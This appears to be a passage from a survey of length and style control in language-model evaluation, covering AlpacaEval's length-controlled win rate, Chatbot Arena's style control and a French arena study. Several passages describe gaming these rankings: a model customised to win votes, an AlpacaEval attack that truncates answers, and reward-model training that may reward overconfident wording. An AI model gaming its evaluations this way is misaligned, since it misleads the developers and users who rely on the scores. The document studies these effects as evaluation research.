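For both language models, quality-gated control scored about a point lower than reward-model training alone on instruction following and slightly lower on hard prompts. Higher creative-writing scores made up for most or all of these losses in the average. Instruction-following scores had already fallen during ordinary training, before any length control, from 53.0 to 40.1 per cent for GLM-4.7-Flash.

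None of these three tests measures calibration, flattery or recall of facts. Li and colleagues' headline results are also about task performance and token counts. Good scores on such measures can't rule out the harm that Lamparth and colleagues found, since it did not show up in MMLU scores either.

Quality-gated control could still encourage overconfidence, because it measures quality by the reward model's score. If that reward model favours confident wording, confident answers are more likely to qualify for the bonus, and those without hedges are more likely to be short enough to receive it. However, the token counts of Weng and colleagues include the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Much of the reduction in length may have come from that reasoning, which would leave hedges in the answer intact. Running the TriviaQA test on their trained policies would help show which effect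 is stronger.

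## Style-adjusted chatbot rankings: changing what is measured

Public rankings influence which version of a language model a company releases. The research group LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena in 2023, and a company called Arena now runs it. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, companies test many variants before a release, and some appear in the public votes under code names. Arena also shares some of the feedback with developers to help them build better models, according to its *How It Works*.

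Such a ranking is a learned objective. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to votes, as engineers do when they train a reward model, but gives each language model a single score for all its answers. By convention, a model rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of beating it in a vote. Developers who select or tune models by this score are optimizing for it, as they would for a reward model's score. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

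### The win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval is a cheaper ranking that uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge. Each model answers 805 prompts, and the judge estimates the probability that each answer is better than a baseline answer, which GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily answer length changes the win rate. Telling the baseline model to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50 to 64.3 per cent, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9 per cent.

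They corrected for this with a logistic regression:

log-odds of a win = model term + φ × tanh(d / s) + prompt term.

Here d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length matters less. The prompt term allows for some prompts being harder than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities. Suppose the model and prompt terms add up to −0.2, φ is 0.8 and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted chance of a win is 60 per cent with the length term and 45 per cent without it.

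The result estimates a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of one variable on another when a mediator is held at a chosen value. Here the mediator is length, because a model's identity affects the length of its answers, and length affects the judge's preference. Fixing length at the baseline's value removes this indirect effect.

If better models write longer answers because they say more, adjusting for length also removes credit for the extra content. The regression estimates φ separately for each model, from how its results vary with relative length across prompts. A model that writes most on the subjects it knows best will have a large φ, so setting the length term to zero removes some of the advantage it gets from its knowledge. The prompt term doesn't prevent this, because it uses the same scale of prompt difficulty for all models.

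Even so, AlpacaEval was meant to predict human votes cheaply, and the adjustment brought it closer to that goal. Across 38 models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for a real difference was modest (p = 0.07). Arena did not yet adjust its own ranking, so the improvement suggests that the GPT-4 judge had favored long answers more than people did.

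Length control also made the ranking harder to game. The baseline model's win rate now varied only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent between the concise and detailed prompts. A Mistral model that used another model to pick the best of 16 answers fell eight places, while an older GPT-4 that wrote much shorter answers rose 20. Claude 2.1's win rate was still 12 points higher with the detailed prompt than with the concise one. Dubois and colleagues count all such variation as gameability, but some of it may fairly reward more useful answers.

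The equal-length prediction is least reliable for models whose answers are almost always longer or almost always shorter than the baseline's, because few of their answers are close to the baseline's length and the regression has to extrapolate. Suppose a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's on half the prompts and three standard deviations longer on the rest. If it wins 55 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second, the regression, leaving out the prompt term, predicts a 39 per cent win rate at equal length. If it wins 57 and 58 per cent, the prediction is 54 per cent. With about 400 prompts in each group, chance could easily produce the difference between these two patterns, but the first puts the model well below the baseline and the second puts it above.

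Dubois and colleagues exploited this kind of weakness by cutting most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7 per cent, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9 per cent because the regression attributed the losses to length. A weak penalty on large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2 per cent, with almost no effect on ordinary models. Even without the penalty, the attack would not have improved a GPT-4 model's score, since every GPT-4 version in the paper's ranking scored at least 30 per cent with its full answers. The penalty makes the regression attribute more of the result to the model, but it can't supply the missing comparisons at equal length.

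### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* applied a similar correction to human votes. It added four variables to the Bradley–Terry model, which measure the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. It divided each difference by the pair's total, so a difference of 20 tokens matters more between short answers than between long ones.

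Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249 per standard deviation, which corresponds to 28 per cent higher odds of winning. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when LMSYS adjusted only for formatting but 0.031 when it also adjusted for length, so much of the apparent preference for lists overlapped with the preference for longer responses.

GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. These changes matched many users' impression that the ranking had undervalued Claude, but that impression is not an independent test.

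Unlike AlpacaEval's, Arena's method uses one length coefficient for all models. The score of a model that always writes short answers can therefore be corrected using votes on other models, which eases the overlap problem. But the method assumes that extra length has the same effect on votes whichever model writes it.

LMSYS described style as a confounder, but a model's identity affects its style, so style is a mediator here too. LMSYS acknowledged in its post that hidden causes could affect both length and quality, and gave the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. As with residual adjustment, models that write long answers would lose some of the credit for such explanations. LMSYS planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting properly.

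Arena extended the method to emoji and tone in April 2025, using a language model to sort each model's replies into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had customised that version of Maverick to win votes, so its fall is some evidence that style control resists gaming.

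But tone can be part of what a user asked for. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them. A correction that gives each tone the same value for every prompt treats a suitable insult the same as an unwelcome one. Arena again warned that positive tone might be related to answer quality.

Some rankings adjust for features that are harder to classify as style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also controls for loading time. Voters preferred slower answers, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from second to seventh, and the ordinary version from second to fourth. But thinking versions did better on difficult prompts, so voters may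 have preferred some of the slower answers because they were better.

### What the default ranking uses now

Style control was once optional, but LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the scores, now lists the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 as the default view. Arena publishes rankings with and without style control for text, user-uploaded images, web search and documents.

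The choice can matter a lot near the top of the ranking. If the 2024 length coefficient of 0.249 still holds, the adjustment takes about 43 points (0.249 × 400 / ln 10) from a model whose answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its opponents'. In the ranking of 22 October 2026, only 37 points separated first place from 27th. LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, found the style coefficients fairly stable over time, but newer models may have changed them.

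Arena doesn't apply the same correction everywhere. In August 2025 it made the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit the default for web search after noticing that style had different effects there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In May 2026 it added a correction for position bias, because voters favoured the answer on the left in comparisons that Arena had begun creating from some ordinary chats. An answer's position on the screen doesn't affect its quality, so this correction is much less likely to over-adjust than one for length.

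### Three versions of a French ranking

The best evidence on how style control changes a ranking comes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) compares three rankings based on about 137,000 votes on 116 models. The raw ranking uses only the votes. The second adjusts for formatting, measured by counts of headers, lists, bold phrases, code blocks and emoji. The third also adjusts for length, readability, vocabulary variety and sentence structure.

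Adjusting for formatting moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th, although the ratings as a whole barely changed (r = 0.985). With the full adjustment, 36 models moved by at least ten places. The official website, which uses style control by default, showed larger changes in a separate snapshot from July 2026. There, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

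First place may look more plausible for GPT-5.3 than 47th, but in the same snapshot Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed 4th. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared their three rankings with results from elsewhere. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order.

| Comparison ranking | Models | Raw | Formatting adjusted | Fully adjusted |
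|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
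| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |
| Arena, raw | 49 | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.710 |
| Arena, style-controlled | 49 | 0.768 | 0.808 | 0.735 |
| Arena in French, raw | 40 | 0.779 | 0.796 | 0.698 |
| Arena in French, style-controlled | 40 | 0.701 | 0.773 | 0.693 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven capability benchmarks and raised it with all four Arena rankings, but none of these changes was statistically clear. The seven falls are not independent, because the benchmarks cover many of the same models and every comparison uses the same adjusted ranking. Only the fall in correlation from 0.792 to 0.710 after full adjustment had a confidence interval that excluded zero. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved furthest on the website, were missing from the broadest benchmark comparison.

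Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that adjustment changes what a ranking tracks, without showing that it tracks capability better. The data could mean that presentation sways voters regardless of content, or that better models also organise their answers more clearly.

Larger samples would not settle the matter, because a rating's correlation with capability can fall even when an adjustment removes only bias. Suppose a model's rating is the sum of its capability, half its use of formatting, and other qualities that voters like. Capability, formatting and the other qualities each have variance one, and the other qualities are unrelated to the first two. If capability and formatting have a correlation of 0.6, the raw rating correlates with capability at 0.77. Removing exactly the formatting bias lowers this to 0.71, because formatting was a proxy for capability. If formatting were unrelated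 to capability, removing it would raise the correlation, even if readers had good reason to value formatting.

The regression coefficients are also hard to interpret as effects of style. Each standard deviation increase in bold text was associated with 29.1 per cent higher odds of winning before Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for which model wrote each answer, and 11.0 per cent higher odds in the full regression. Vocabulary variety, the share of different words in each stretch of 50, had a larger association of 16.8 per cent, but it may partly reflect how specific an answer is.

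The association between style and winning also varied with the task. Code blocks had almost no association with winning overall, but they were associated with 13.1 per cent higher odds of winning on programming prompts and 6.1 per cent lower odds on writing prompts. A single coefficient for code blocks therefore corrects too little on one kind of prompt and in the wrong direction on the other. The researchers sorted prompts by keywords and did not validate the categories, so these figures are only suggestive.

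In the formatting model, the association between bold text and winning also fell in longer conversations, from 30.1 per cent after one user message to 7.4 per cent after several. Voters may rely less on visual cues once they have seen more of each model's work, but people who continue a conversation may differ from those who stop.

### Resisting gaming or reporting both

The case for a style-adjusted default rests on incentives. If developers can gain dozens of points by making answers longer, a raw ranking encourages them to do so whether or not readers benefit. AlpacaEval shows that length control can greatly reduce such gains, and the adjusted score doesn't have to measure quality perfectly for this to work.

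But adjustment creates its own incentives. On a ranking like Arena's, extra text raises a model's adjusted score only if its effect on votes exceeds the fitted coefficient for length. Suppose a developer adds useful detail that makes answers one standard deviation longer and raises the log-odds of winning by 0.2. The model gains 35 points from votes but loses 43 through the adjustment, so a change that voters like lowers its score by about 8 points. Developers can also still game features that the regression omits, such as an enthusiastic tone.

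Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw rankings beside adjusted ones, using an adjustment the arena has specified in advance. The gap between a model's two ranks shows how much its position depends on presentation, but not whether that dependence is a fault. However, companies can advertise whichever rank is higher, and GPT-5.3 could have been described as either 1st or 47th. Most readers will also see only the default ranking, so an arena that publishes both still has to choose which to show first. It should state what its adjustment removes.

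The two rankings are most useful together when a developer is choosing between candidate models. If a candidate improves only in the raw ranking, the gain may come from presentation. If the improvement appears only in the adjusted ranking, the answers may have become terser without becoming better. Reading the answers can help tell these cases from real improvements.

A randomised experiment could settle part of the dispute. Zilinskas and colleagues propose showing voters the same content with different formatting, which would reveal how many votes the formatting causes. Length is harder to test this way, because making an answer longer without adding content would test only the effect of padding. Votes caused by formatting may also be deserved, since the formatting may make an answer more useful. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar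 cues helped people learn from teaching materials.
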